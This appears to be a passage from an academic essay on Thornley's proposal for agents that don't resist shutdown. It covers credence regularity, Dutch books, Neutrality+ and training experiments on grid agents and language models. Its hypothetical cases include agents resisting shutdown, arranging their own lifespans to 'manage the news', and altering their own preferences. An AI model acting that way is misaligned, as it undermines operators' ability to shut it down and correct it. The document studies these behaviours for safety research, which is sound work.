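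An agent that gives every length a positive probability also gives a positive probability to every proposition that holds for at least one length, such as "an even number of timesteps". There are uncountably many such propositions, since there are uncountably many sets of whole numbers. This is consistent with the countability proof, which limits only mutually exclusive outcomes. The protection against weak Dutch books also covers any finite set of fair bets on the agent's length.

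An agent can't have a uniform probability distribution over infinitely many lengths. If every length had the same positive probability, the probabilities of finitely many lengths would add up to more than 1. If every length had probability zero, then by countable additivity the total would be zero. *Herkansing voor infinitesimalen?* makes the same point about a fair lottery on the whole numbers, which no standard probability function can describe. An agent could drop countable additivity and give each length probability zero, but then it would be certain to outlast any given number of timesteps. A competent agent has no reason to be certain of this, since its hardware will wear out and its operators may shut it down.

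### Regularity over a single partition

Thornley's argument therefore requires much less than full regularity. The agent only has to give positive probability to every possible trajectory-length, conditional on each available action. It can still give zero probability to a dart's landing on an exact point or to an endless run of heads.

It can even give probability zero to most trajectories. Suppose a robot arm can stop at any real-numbered angle during the agent's first timestep. There are then uncountably many trajectories of length 1, and most must have probability zero, but length 1 as a whole can still have probability 1/4. Similarly, an agent that chose between two actions at every timestep forever would have uncountably many possible endless trajectories, all in the single cell "never shut down".

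The number of available actions makes no difference either. If the agent can apply any real-numbered force to a lever, it can't give every choice of force a positive credence. But each choice offers its own lottery, and each lottery can give every length a positive probability, provided that the agent has probabilities conditional on actions it gives zero credence. This is still possible with infinitely many lengths, though they may raise difficulties for the strengthened form of Neutrality.

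The argument depends on counting lifespans in timesteps. If a lifespan were an exact duration, there would be uncountably many, and an agent that spread its credence smoothly over them would give each one zero credence. Two such lotteries would count as same-length by Thornley's definition, even if one covered the next minute and the other the next century, because neither gives any exact duration a positive probability. The definition would then no longer be useful. Rounding durations to the nearest second would restore a countable partition, and a digital agent works in discrete steps anyway.

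The uncountable cases still raise some difficulty for the reasons for regularity. The free bet and the charge of stubbornness apply to any possible proposition with credence zero, including the proposition that a dart lands at a particular point. If every such zero made an agent incompetent, no agent with real-valued credences could think competently about darts. So Thornley needs a reason to treat zeros for lifespans as worse than these. Part of the answer is that an agent can avoid zeros for lifespans even with real-valued credences. Zeros for lifespans can also do more harm, because an agent may have to decide whether to save its work before timestep 10, whereas it will probably never have to act on whether a dart hit a fraction.

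## Limits of the rule against assigning zero

The problem with uncountable sets doesn't arise for lifespans, but an agent can acquire zeros over any set of possibilities by learning. Conditioning assigns zero to the negation of the evidence, so an agent that starts out regular usually stops being regular the first time it learns something. Döring (2000), in *Conditional Probability and Dutch Books*, therefore wants probability axioms that don't imply regularity, since axioms that did would rule out conditioning. But Hájek thinks conditioning also runs into trouble without some version of regularity.

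Many of these zeros are harmless, such as when an agent is certain that it has received a message. But some concern the agent's lifespan. Suppose an agent gives its off-switch a 0.999 chance of working. Allow is then 0.999|1| + 0.001|2|. If Resist is 0.01|1| + 0.99|2|, the two lotteries are same-length.

If the agent then learns for certain that the switch works, Allow becomes 1|1|, which gives the earlier paperclip case in which a POST-agent sometimes resists. This is awkward for Thornley, because conditioning has created the kind of zero that he says competent agents don't have.

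Lewis would reply that regularity applies only to initial credences, which belong to agents Hájek calls "Bayesian Superbabies". This reply removes the conflict with conditioning, but it doesn't help Thornley much, since his claim is about agents at the moment they choose, and a deployed agent will have learned a great deal by then. Hájek doubts regularity even for superbabies. It is metaphysically possible that no thinking thing exists, so a superbaby would have to give this some credence. That seems irrational, since a thinker who bets that there are no thinkers can never win.

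The other reply is that evidence is never quite certain, as Jeffrey conditioning allows. An agent can get similar protection from ordinary conditioning by being careful about what it counts as evidence. Suppose it learns only that a test log shows "pass", and that a broken switch would still produce a pass one time in a thousand. The agent's credence that the switch is broken falls from 0.001 to about one in a million, and Allow becomes roughly 0.999999|1| + 0.000001|2|. The agent is certain about the log but still gives both lifespans some credence. This seems the better reply, though it depends on the agent never storing "the switch works" as a settled fact.

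### Regularity and expected utility

In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek (2012) rejects the usual defences of regularity and argues that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational action, on which agents maximise expected utility.

Suppose an agent makes one paperclip per timestep and has a one-in-a-billion credence that it will run forever, whatever it does. Its expected number of paperclips is then infinite under every action. That number would still be infinite if the agent made two per timestep, so an agent that maximised expected paperclips would have no reason to work faster. Giving zero credence to running forever could make the expected number finite, but regularity forbids that.

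Leaving out the endless life doesn't always keep the expected total finite. The slowly shrinking probabilities from the previous section give length n a probability of 1/(2n(n + 1)). At one paperclip per timestep, length n adds 1/(2(n + 1)) to the expected total, and the sum of these amounts over all n is infinite.

A Bayesian could reply that there is a maximum utility that any life can have, which keeps every expectation finite. A POST-agent also has some protection, because under Neutrality it compares options length by length, and a life of any finite length contains finitely many paperclips.

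Hájek still considers zeros a problem, because they cause trouble for decision theory too. As with the free bets earlier, expected utility can rank two options equally even though one might turn out better and can't turn out worse. Zeros also cause problems for the usual definition of independence, on which A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). By that test, any proposition with probability zero is independent of itself, even though learning that a dart hit the point 1/2, for example, settles whether it did.

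An agent can also violate regularity by having no credence in a possibility at all. Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, think an agent deciding what to do can't have credences in its own options, because it must regard the choice as open. Such an agent could still have credences in each lifespan given each action, but it couldn't get them from the ratio formula, which requires a credence in the action.

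Hájek proves in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that every probability assignment has trouble spots, which are genuine possibilities that get zero, an infinitesimal, a vague value or no value. He would revise the theory by starting from conditional probabilities, as Popper did. But the theorem doesn't imply that any lifespan must be a trouble spot. An agent can prevent this by giving each lifespan a positive probability.

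### What "possible" means

Philosophers who accept regularity have disagreed about which propositions count as possible. Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* compares their versions. Shimony, Kemeny and Carnap meant logical possibility. In a narrow sense, this covers everything consistent with the laws of logic. In a broader sense, it excludes whatever we can rule out a priori, without relying on observation. Lewis seems to have meant metaphysical possibility, which covers the ways the world could have been. Stalnaker meant epistemic possibility, or compatibility with what the agent knows.

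The table shows where these differ. The last column assumes an agent that knows the relevant facts, such as basic chemistry and how its own timer works.

| Proposition | Logical (narrow) | Logical (broad) | Metaphysical | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some bachelor is married | possible | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Water is not H₂O | possible | possible | impossible | impossible |
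| An asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE | possible | possible | possible | impossible |
| The grid agent's life has length 3 though it left the button alone | possible | possible | possible | impossible |

The second row relies on a common view that water couldn't have been anything but H₂O, even though chemists had to discover what it was.

Each version has awkward results. The narrow logical version requires some credence that there are married bachelors. Hájek notes that it also requires some credence that Clinton is the number 17, and some that the axioms of probability are false. The metaphysical version permits certainty that water is H₂O, although this is the sort of empirical discovery defenders of regularity want people to stay open-minded about. The epistemic version permits certainty about the asteroid on evidence well short of proof.

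Hájek finds a doxastic version more plausible, on which a proposition is possible if the agent's beliefs leave it open, but he still rejects it because of dart throws. Tang points out that this version also becomes trivial if giving a proposition zero credence is enough to rule it out, because then no agent can violate the rule.

The choice of version makes a large difference to Thornley's claim. On the logical and metaphysical versions, it is always possible for the timer to fail, so a regular agent gives length 3 some credence even if it leaves the button alone. On the epistemic version, an agent that knows its timer works may give length 3 zero credence. The more an agent knows about its off-switch, the more such zero credences it may have.

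Tang proposes instead that an agent should have credence 1 in a proposition only if we can rule out a priori that the agent has credence 1 in it and is wrong. An agent may be certain that it exists, at least if having a credence requires existing. God, if omniscient, may be certain of everything. But an ordinary agent should not be certain about the asteroid or the timer, because it could be certain and wrong.

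This version probably suits Thornley best, because it rules out the zeros he objects to without requiring an agent to doubt its own existence. But it is strict enough that an agent at timestep 4 would have to keep a little credence in a life of length 2, in case its step counter is wrong. Tang also concedes that the rule has the usual problem with darts, and aims to find the best formulation of regularity rather than to defend it. So Thornley would still need a reason to think competent agents follow the rule.

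### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

No version of the rule helps with a hypothesis that the agent has never thought of. An agent has credences only in a particular set of propositions, and a hypothesis outside that set gets no number. When Cromwell wrote his letter in 1650, nobody had a credence in general relativity, high or low. An agent can't learn about such a hypothesis by conditioning, because it has no prior credence to update.

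As a precaution, an agent can reserve some credence for "something else". Suppose it gives 0.60 to the hypothesis that a timer determines when it stops, 0.35 to the hypothesis that its operators decide, and 0.05 to something else. It then observes an event that had probability 0.01 given the timer and 0.02 given the operators' decision. The reserve should presumably grow, since neither hypothesis made the event likely. But the change depends on how probable the event was given "something else", and the agent has little basis for choosing that number. The reserve rises to about 0.66 if the agent chooses 0.5, but falls to about 0.04 if it chooses 0.01.

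Holding some credence in reserve stops the agent from dividing all of it among the explanations it has thought of, and leaves room for a new one, such as a failing power supply. But conditioning doesn't determine how much of the reserve should go to the new explanation, because thinking of a hypothesis isn't the same as learning that a proposition is true.

A reserve works better for lifespans than for explanations, because an agent can list the possible lengths without knowing what might cause them. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.999 to the causes it understands, all of which imply length 1 if it allows shutdown. It spreads the remaining 0.001 over every length, with half for length 1, a quarter for length 2 and so on, so length 2 gets 0.00025. If the agent keeps a reserve like this under every action, all its lotteries are same-length.

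This satisfies Thornley's definition, but 0.00025 may be a poor estimate because the agent chose it without knowing anything about the causes it is meant to cover.

### How much evidence a tiny prior needs

An agent that gives H a credence of 10^-30 needs 30/log₁₀(L) independent observations to reach even odds if each favours H by a factor of L. This is ten observations when L is 1,000, as calculated earlier, and more when L is smaller.

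| How many times more probable each observation is given H | Observations to reach even odds | Observations to reach credence 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 30 | 33 |
| 2 | 100 | 110 |
| 1.01 | about 6,900 | about 7,600 |

Each head doubles the odds that a coin is two-headed rather than fair. Someone who starts with a probability of 10^-30 that the coin has two heads would need to see 100 heads in a row to think this as likely as not.

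Some questions can't be settled by any amount of a given kind of evidence. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) describes someone who is told the result of each toss of a coin and must work out both its bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but not the denomination. Statisticians call this nonidentifiability.

An agent could have the same problem with its operators' messages. Suppose it gives length 10 a credence of 10^-30. It also gives a credence of 10^-6 to a fault that repeatedly puts the message "ten timesteps" in its inbox, whatever its actual lifespan. If both hypotheses make each message equally probable, no number of messages changes the ratio between them. The agent becomes nearly certain of the fault, and its credence in length 10 never rises above about 10^-24. It would need a different kind of evidence, such as a look at the timer,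 to raise it further.

### Learning the wrong chances

David Freedman found a more surprising failure in 1963. Suppose an agent reads the logs of many independent earlier runs to learn the probability of each run length. Statisticians call the agent's prior consistent at a hypothesis if, when that hypothesis is true, the agent's credence concentrates ever more tightly around it, with probability 1, as the agent reads more logs.

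If only finitely many lengths are possible, Freedman's result is reassuring. The prior can be consistent at a hypothesis even if it gives that hypothesis probability zero. It is consistent there if and only if it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the hypothesis, meaning every range of hypotheses around it, however narrow.

Avoiding zero probabilities is no longer enough to ensure that the agent learns the truth when there are infinitely many possible lengths. Freedman proved that for any two hypotheses, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first but leads the agent to converge on the second when the first is true.

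For example, suppose the true chance of a run ending at each timestep is 1/2. The agent gives nearly all its credence to a false hypothesis, F, on which the chance is 1/4. It divides the rest among truncated versions of the truth, with a credence of 10^(−4^k) in version k. Version k gives lengths up to k the right relative probabilities, but rules out runs longer than k timesteps.

The versions get closer to the truth as k grows, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive probability. But each one is false, and a long enough run refutes it. The agent then has to rely on versions with larger k, to which it gave much less credence.

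| Runs observed | Typical longest run | Prior credence in the best surviving version | How strongly the data favour it over F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10 | about 10^-1,000,000 | about 10^125 |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 | about 10^-1,000,000,000,000 | about 10^125,000 |

The evidence gets stronger, but the priors it has to overcome shrink much faster. The agent becomes ever more confident of F.

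If the agent had given the true hypothesis a credence of 10^-30, it would have reached even odds after about 240 runs. More generally, a prior is consistent at every hypothesis to which it gives positive probability, because Freedman also proved that any prior gives probability zero to the set of hypotheses at which it is inconsistent. But the agent can't give every hypothesis positive probability, because there are uncountably many ways to assign chances to the lengths.

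In 1965, Freedman showed that most priors fail at most hypotheses, in a topological sense of "most". In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman found that fairly natural priors can fail even in the familiar problem of estimating a quantity from repeated measurements when the distribution of the errors is unknown.

These failures are avoidable. Belot notes that consistent priors exist even with infinitely many outcomes. Statisticians also have a rule of thumb that when finitely many unknown numbers describe the space of hypotheses, spreading credence over the whole space is enough for consistency. For example, an agent that assumed a constant chance of ending at each timestep would only have to learn that chance. If it spread its credence over all the possible values, it would soon learn that the chance is 1/2, provided the chance really is constant.

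The agent in the example always gives every length positive credence, because F does. So an agent can meet Thornley's condition, read a million logs and still be badly wrong about how long it is likely to run.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot's own argument concerns a zero that ordinary Bayesian agents can't avoid. Imagine an endless record of whether an agent's operators paused it each day. The agent has to judge whether the pauses will ever stop for good. No finite record settles this, since another pause could always follow. The agent counts as succeeding if its credence eventually stays on the right side of 1/2, and fails otherwise.

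A standard theorem implies that if the agent conditions and obeys the axioms, including countable additivity, it gives probability zero to failing. Yet the operators could make some agents fail quite easily. Belot calls an agent open-minded about the question if, whatever it has seen, some further days would bring its credence to at least 1/2 and some other further days would bring it below 1/2. The operators could proceed like this:

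1. Choose a series of days that brings the agent's credence to at least 1/2.
2. Add a series of days that brings it below 1/2.
3. Repeat both steps forever.

The agent keeps changing its mind and never settles on an answer.

Belot also shows that failure is typical for open-minded agents, in a topological sense that a game can illustrate. Two players take turns adding a finite number of days to the record. A set of records is typical if the second player can force the finished record into it, whatever the first player does. The second player can force failure just by making the agent change its mind on every turn.

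Belot objects that a Bayesian agent must be certain it will succeed. He doesn't blame the agent for failing, since the same argument applies to any open-minded method, Bayesian or not. He accuses Bayesianism of "forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty", and Cromwell asked the Church of Scotland for a very similar modesty.

Adam Elga replied that Bayesians can be modest if they give up countable additivity, as de Finetti did. Nielsen and Stewart extend this reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. They prove that, for any probabilities over finite records, some finitely additive probability function agrees with them on every finite record and gives probability 1 to every typical set in its domain. An agent with these credences would make the same short-run predictions as an ordinary Bayesian, but would expect to fail wherever failure was typical.

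Nielsen and Stewart also defend Belot against a common misreading. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, call his topological standards self-defeating because they would require extreme credences about long-run frequencies. This would be a good objection if Belot required modesty. Someone sure that a coin is fair, for example, would then be at fault for giving probability 1 to its landing heads half the time in the long run, because the sequences in which it doesn't are the topologically typical ones. But Nielsen and Stewart argue that Belot needs only the weaker claim that modesty is sometimes permissible.

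Giving up countable additivity has a drawback. In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong and colleagues (2020) argue that the credences proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart are deceptive, meaning that they can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. An agent that expects its updating to make it certain of a falsehood seems to have a worse problem than overconfidence.

In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger keeps countable additivity and questions the argument's use of topology. Topology deals with closeness and limits, while probability deals with degrees of belief, so a topologically large set needn't have a positive probability. He adds that being open-minded in Belot's sense about some questions requires being closed-minded about others, and that this closed-mindedness can be reasonable.

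Huttegger also points out that nobody sees an infinite record. If the agent gives every finite record a positive probability, each is compatible with both eventual success and eventual failure, so no observation could reveal which will happen. He then uses a later theory of Kolmogorov's that treats two sets of records as the same if they differ only by a set with probability zero. In this theory, the set of failures counts as empty. The point about finite records seems stronger than this last step, since the agent's own probabilities determine which differences the theory ignores, and Belot's complaint is about those probabilities.

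Belot's problem doesn't affect every subject of inquiry. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problems in which convergence to the truth is typical, but also shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it isn't.

How long an agent will run is one of the easier problems. Any hypothesis that it will run for exactly n timesteps is settled by timestep n + 1. The only hypothesis about its lifespan that no finite record can confirm is that it will run forever. The agent described earlier gave a credence of 1/2 to running forever and 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ to running for n timesteps. Its credence in running forever rises to 8/9 once it has run past timestep 3, and to about 0.999 past timestep 10. If it runs forever, this credence approaches 1.

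## Testing the claim on agents that can be shut down

Thornley's claim concerns agents at the moment of choice, so the probability that matters is that of length l given both an action b and the agent's evidence so far, E:

P(l | b and E) = P(l and b and E) / P(b and E)

Suppose the agent's initial credences were regular over every combination of a length, an action and a body of evidence, and it has updated by conditioning ever since. This ratio, and so the agent's credence in l given b, is then zero only if b and E together rule out l.

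Regularity over lengths alone isn't enough. An agent could start with credence 0.5 in each of lengths 1 and 2, and still give length 1 zero probability given b, because all its credence in length 1 is in cases where it does something other than b. It needs positive credence in length 1, b and the evidence occurring together. It can give every such combination of length, action and evidence positive credence if there are only countably many, which is true when its evidence is digital and its possible actions can be listed.

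### A sensor reading and a disconnected switch

Suppose an agent's operators will press its off-switch after timestep 1. The agent's life will have length 1 if the switch is connected and length 2 if it is disconnected. The agent has credence 0.01 that the switch is disconnected. A sensor reports "disconnected" with probability 0.99 if the switch is disconnected and 0.001 if it is connected. When the sensor reports "disconnected", the agent's credence rises to 0.0099/0.01089, or about 0.91.

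The operators then ask the agent to plug the switch back in, and the agent expects this to work 95% of the time. A second agent is in the same position, except that its evidence is the fact that the switch is disconnected rather than a sensor's report.

| Agent's evidence | Leave the switch | Reconnect the switch | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads "disconnected" | 0.09\|1\| + 0.91\|2\| | 0.95\|1\| + 0.05\|2\| | same-length |
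| The switch is disconnected | 1\|2\| | 0.95\|1\| + 0.05\|2\| | part-shared-length |

The mismatch arises when evidence excludes a length under one action but leaves it open under another. Certainty about the switch is not enough to cause it. If the agent had no way to reconnect the switch, all its options would give 1|2| and would be same-length.

As with the test log earlier, a designer can prevent this by having the agent treat only its sensor reports as certain. Doing so probably matters more in practice than the choice of prior.

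But the same-length agent isn't always the more cooperative one. Suppose the agent cares only about paperclips, and reconnecting the switch leaves it with one fewer paperclip however long it runs. By Neutrality, the agent with the sensor report always leaves the switch disconnected. The certain agent lacks a preference, so it sometimes reconnects the switch.

This doesn't contradict Thornley, who aims for agents that don't resist shutdown and sets aside corrigibility, which also requires agents to repair safety measures. Operators who want repairs would have to train the agent to value them at each length.

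### Actions that seem to fix the length

Whether deleting itself leaves an agent with only one possible lifespan depends partly on what counts as shutdown. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, and counts never receiving the signal as one of the possible lifespans. On that definition, an agent that erases its own files has incapacitated itself, much like a robot that walks in front of a car, and its lifespan still depends on when the signal comes.

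If erasing itself counts as shutdown, it also matters how we describe the action. An agent that issues a delete command can't be sure that the command will work. It may lack the right permissions, or its operators may restore it from a backup. Issuing the command is therefore compatible with running for ten more timesteps, and a regular prior gives some credence to both happening. But if we describe the action as "successfully deleting itself now", the description entails the length, so no prior can give positive probability to the agent taking that action and running for any other length. So the claim about same-length lotteries works only if an agent's options are things like commands and attempts, which leave the result open.

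Thornley relies on a similar assumption when he discusses agents that "manage the news", by arranging in advance to live longer after good news or to die sooner after bad news. In his example, an agent earns $2 in its first two timesteps. Half the time, it gets bad news and earns nothing in the third timestep. The other half of the time, it gets good news and would earn $3 in the third timestep, but has only a 20% chance of reaching it. It could build a robot that raises this chance to 80%.

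Given a life of length 2, the agent earns $2 whether or not it builds the robot. But given a life of length 3, good news is more likely if it builds the robot, which raises the agent's expected total from $2.50 to about $3.33. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it is free. Thornley replies that building it will normally cost something, and that an agent satisfying a strengthened form of Neutrality wouldn't build it at a cost of $1.

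He also thinks agents able to manage the news easily and secretly would mostly arrange to shut themselves down at once after all but the very best news, which is fairly harmless. Here he assumes that they can't raise the probability of immediate shutdown to 1. An action that did would give every longer length zero probability.

One of Thornley's examples does involve complete certainty. A rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road, with a 50% chance of being wrecked, or wait for a gap in the traffic. Either way, it is certain that the shutdown signal will come at timestep 5, so the two lotteries are same-length. The robot waits because its expected utility is 3 if it waits and 2 if it crosses. But Thornley's argument about bets implies that a competent robot wouldn't be certain when the signal will come, so the example is best read as a simplification.

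### An action the agent will never take

The ratio formula is undefined for actions that an agent is certain it won't take. Suppose a POST-agent always allows shutdown and knows this. Its credence that it will resist is zero, so the formula for its credence in any length given Resist divides zero by zero. The agent then has no lottery to compare with Allow, and can't tell whether the conditions of Neutrality hold.

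The agent could use a Popper function, or a predictive model that takes any action as an input, just as a chess program can work out what follows from a terrible move it will never play. Occasionally acting at random would also help. The agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* sometimes acted at random during training, with a probability that fell from 0.5 to 0.001, so no available action ever had zero probability.

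A harder problem is that the argument from competence has little force for actions the agent never takes. The agent faces the ruinous bets only after it performs b, so if b is driving into the sea, a delivery robot that never does this never faces them. If the robot's lottery for driving into the sea contains a zero that its other lotteries lack, no evidence or bet will ever expose the mistake. The robot can't lose money even on a bet conditional on driving into the sea, because the bet is always called off.

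This matters less for a POST-agent choosing between Allow and Resist. If Resist gives length 1 zero probability and Allow doesn't, the agent lacks a preference between them and will sometimes resist. When it does, it will be certain that its life won't have length 1, and the argument applies. But Thornley's claim covers every available action of every competent agent, so he would need a different argument for actions that an agent reliably avoids.

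### Neutrality+

Neutrality settles a choice only when one option is at least as good as the other at every length. Many useful choices don't meet this condition, because investments pay off only if the agent lives long enough. In Thornley's case Exploit or Invest, an agent works to increase its user's bank balance. Exploit earns $1 at timestep 1 and nothing more, while Invest earns nothing at timestep 1 and $3 at timestep 2. With either action, the agent has a 0.01 probability of living for one timestep and a 0.99 probability of living for two.

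Exploit is better at length 1 and Invest is better at length 2, so Neutrality leaves the choice open. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition called Neutrality+. For same-length lotteries X and Y that give positive probability to finitely many lengths, the agent always chooses X over Y if

Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ)

where the sums run over every length i with positive probability, and uᵢ(Xᵢ) is the expected utility of X given that the agent's life has length i. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. In this case, Exploit gives a total of $1 at either length, so its sum is 2. Invest gives $0 and $3, so its sum is 3, and the agent invests.

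Adding utilities across lengths makes sense only if they share a scale. The agent never prefers a life of one length to a life of another, so its preferences between single lives can't supply one. Thornley adapts a method from Frank Ramsey. If the agent is indifferent between a coin toss that gives X at length l or Y at length m and a coin toss that gives Y at length l or X at length m, then the difference between X and Y is equally large at both lengths. Developers can train this indifference into the agent. For example, they can train it to be indifferent between these two lotteries:

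- a half chance of earning $1 in a life of length 1, and a half chance of earning nothing in a life of length 2
- a half chance of earning nothing in a life of length 1, and a half chance of earning $1 in a life of length 2

A dollar then counts equally at either length.

The proof of Neutrality+ uses this scale together with Neutrality, Transitivity and a weak form of the independence axiom. We can follow it in the case of Exploit and Invest, writing (0, 3) for a lottery that yields $0 at length 1 and $3 at length 2, with some positive probability on each:

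1. By Neutrality, the agent prefers Invest, which is (0, 3), to an even chance of the two lengths with earnings of (0, 2.50).
2. Because a dollar counts equally at both lengths, the agent is indifferent between (0, 2.50) and (1.25, 1.25) when the lengths are equally likely.
3. By Neutrality again, the agent prefers (1.25, 1.25) to Exploit, which is (1, 1).
4. By Transitivity, it prefers Invest to Exploit.

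The actual probabilities of the lengths play no part in this, as long as they are positive.

### One in a million and zero

Under Neutrality+, the difference between a tiny probability and zero matters as much as it could. We can keep the earnings in Exploit or Invest fixed and vary the probability of length 2, which is the same for both actions.

| Probability of length 2 | Expected dollars: Exploit, Invest | Sum of utilities: Exploit, Invest | Choice under Neutrality+ |
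|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1, 2.97 | 2, 3 | Invest |
| 0.000001 | 1, 0.000003 | 2, 3 | Invest |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Exploit |

An agent that maximised expected dollars would stop investing once the probability of length 2 fell below one in three. The neutral+ agent keeps investing even when that probability is one in a million, and stops only when it is exactly zero. If the probability is zero under just one of the two actions, the lotteries are part-shared-length and the neutral+ agent chooses between them at random.

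Thornley proposes that developers make the agent less extreme by setting the scales so that a dollar counts for less at some lengths than at others. If $1 at length l adds as much utility as 50 cents at length m, the agent behaves as though length l were half as likely as length m. With a weight of 0.99 on length 1 and 0.01 on length 2, Exploit would score 1 and Invest 0.03, so the agent would choose Exploit.

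But the weights don't change with the evidence, so even the agent's accurate beliefs about its lifespan have almost no influence on what it does. If it learns that it will almost certainly run for only one timestep, it will still choose by the weights it got in training until the probability of some length reaches exactly zero.

Sometimes this makes the agent admirably careful. In the earlier example, where the agent can save its work in case its life has length 10, an ordinary agent with a one-in-a-million credence in that length wouldn't spend a second to protect an hour of work. A neutral+ agent with equal weights on a thousand lengths would, as long as it had any positive credence in length 10, however small.

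Ignoring the size of the probabilities also leads the agent into bad bets. Suppose length 2 has a probability of one in a million, and someone offers the agent a $1 ticket that pays $3 if its life has length 2. The agent gives the two lengths equal weight, so it buys the ticket because the $2 gain at length 2 outweighs the $1 loss at length 1. Its expected loss is almost the whole dollar. An agent with zero credence in length 2 would refuse. Thornley objects to zero credences because they lead to terrible bets on lifespans, but Neutrality+ can lead to terrible bets even without them.

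### A Dutch book against neutral+ agents

The bets also weaken one of Thornley's reasons for expecting competent agents to condition. Even if a neutral+ agent conditions perfectly, its bets on its own lifespan don't follow its credences, so a bookmaker can use Lewis's strategy against it.

Suppose the agent's life may have length 1 or 2, and it gives them equal weight. Its operators might send a message, with probability 0.2 if the length is 1 and 0.6 if it is 2. The fair price of a ticket for this agent is the average of what it would expect to collect at each length. The bookmaker sells it three tickets before it knows whether the message will come:

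- For £30, a ticket that pays £100 if the message comes and the length is 2.
- For £45, a ticket that pays £75 if the message doesn't come.
- For £10, a ticket that pays £25 if the message comes.

These cost £85. If no message comes, the agent collects £75 and has lost £10. If the message comes, it collects £25. The agent now believes length 2 is more likely than before, but its weights are still equal, so it will sell for £50 a ticket that pays £100 if its length is 2. This sale cancels out the ticket it bought for £30. It has received £75 in total and has again lost £10. If the bookmaker made each price a penny better for the agent, Neutrality+ would require an agent that judged the bets one at a time to accept them all.

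An agent could avoid the loss by planning ahead and refusing to sell at £50, but it would then depart from Neutrality+ after the message came. Thornley accepts that neutral agents violate the independence axiom and that money pumps exist for agents that do. He worries that such agents might change their own preferences to protect themselves, though he expects this to be difficult, costly and easy for people to notice.

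That may be a good reason not to worry about bookmakers, but it also makes it hard to say that competent agents must avoid every sure loss, since the agents Thornley hopes to build wouldn't. He could still say that conditioning helps agents predict the world, which a neutral+ agent needs to do as much as any other.

### Infinitely many lengths

Neutrality+ applies only to lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, but a regular agent with no upper limit on its lifespan has infinitely many. With equal weights, the sums could be infinite for every option, like the expected paperclip totals earlier.

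Thornley remarks that developers can avoid infinite sums by choosing the scales carefully. For example, they could give length n a weight of 1/2ⁿ. Earning $1 at every length then gives a sum of 1, and earning $2 gives 2. If the agent earns $1 per timestep, its total at length n is n dollars, and the sum is 2, which is still finite. But if its total doubles every timestep, each length adds the same amount and the sum is infinite again, so the weights have to shrink faster than the agent's best possible earnings grow.

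The proof would also need changes to handle infinitely many lengths. It constructs a lottery that gives every length the same probability, which is impossible in that case, and it moves utility between two lengths at a time until one option is better at every length, which might never happen. Both problems look fixable, since the probabilities in the constructed lottery don't need to be equal, but the published proof covers only finitely many lengths.

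### Training agents in grids

The agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* learned in grids like the one described earlier, with coins and a delay button. In the main grid, a run lasted four timesteps, or eight if the agent pressed the button. Each agent was very simple, with a table listing the probability of every move in every situation, and training adjusted these probabilities.

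The training method lowers an agent's reward for repeating the same trajectory-length. An agent plays the same grid many times without being able to remember its earlier runs. On run i, its reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is how often it has already chosen the present length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, here 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the shorter one twice. On the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 if it chooses the shorter length again and about 1.11 if it chooses the longer one. Since the agent can't remember which it chose before, the best it can do is to choose at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

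The researchers trained ten agents this way and ten with ordinary rewards, for 131,072 runs each. They measured each agent's evenness score, described earlier, and the fraction of the available coins it collected given the length it chose.

| Training | Evenness between lengths | Fraction of available coins |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Lower rewards for repeated lengths | 0.9945 | 0.900 |

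The method doesn't require developers to know exactly how much an agent could earn at each length. In another grid, the researchers left out the division by m and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. The evenness score stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, though an agent that scores 0.5 still chooses one length about 89% of the time.

Nothing in the grids depended on chance, so these agents chose between trajectories, not true lotteries. The experiments therefore show that training can produce POST in simple agents, but they can't test whether those agents would be neutral between lotteries. They also can't test the claim about credences, because a table of moves contains probabilities for the agent's actions but none for how long it will live.

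### Training language models

Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks. Their agents trained in one set of grids and then acted in grids they hadn't seen. With two standard training algorithms, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for evenness and collected 11% and 17% more of the available coins than agents trained with ordinary rewards, which scored 0 for evenness. Cullen and colleagues think the randomness may have stopped the agents from learning the training grids too closely.

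They also trained four language models on 2,048 written tasks. In a typical task, the model could choose to be shut down after 50,000 or 100,000 timesteps, and to produce better or worse work before then. On new tasks, the trained models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for evenness and nearly always chose the better work. Models trained with ordinary rewards scored at most 0.06 for evenness. Cullen and colleagues got these figures by rerunning the experiments with the options in random order, after they found that option order had partly caused some earlier results.

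All the training tasks offered fixed lifespans, but one test offered true lotteries. In one example, a model writing a case brief has a 65% chance of being shut down after 60,000 timesteps and a 35% chance of being shut down after 110,000. The brief would score 3 in the first case and 9 in the second. The model can spend time on a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. This raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50 but makes the work worse at each length, so a model that satisfied Neutrality would never spend time on the script.

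The table shows how often the models paid to change their chances, in this test and in another where paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test: ordinary training | Main test: POST training | Small-gain test: ordinary training | Small-gain test: POST training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
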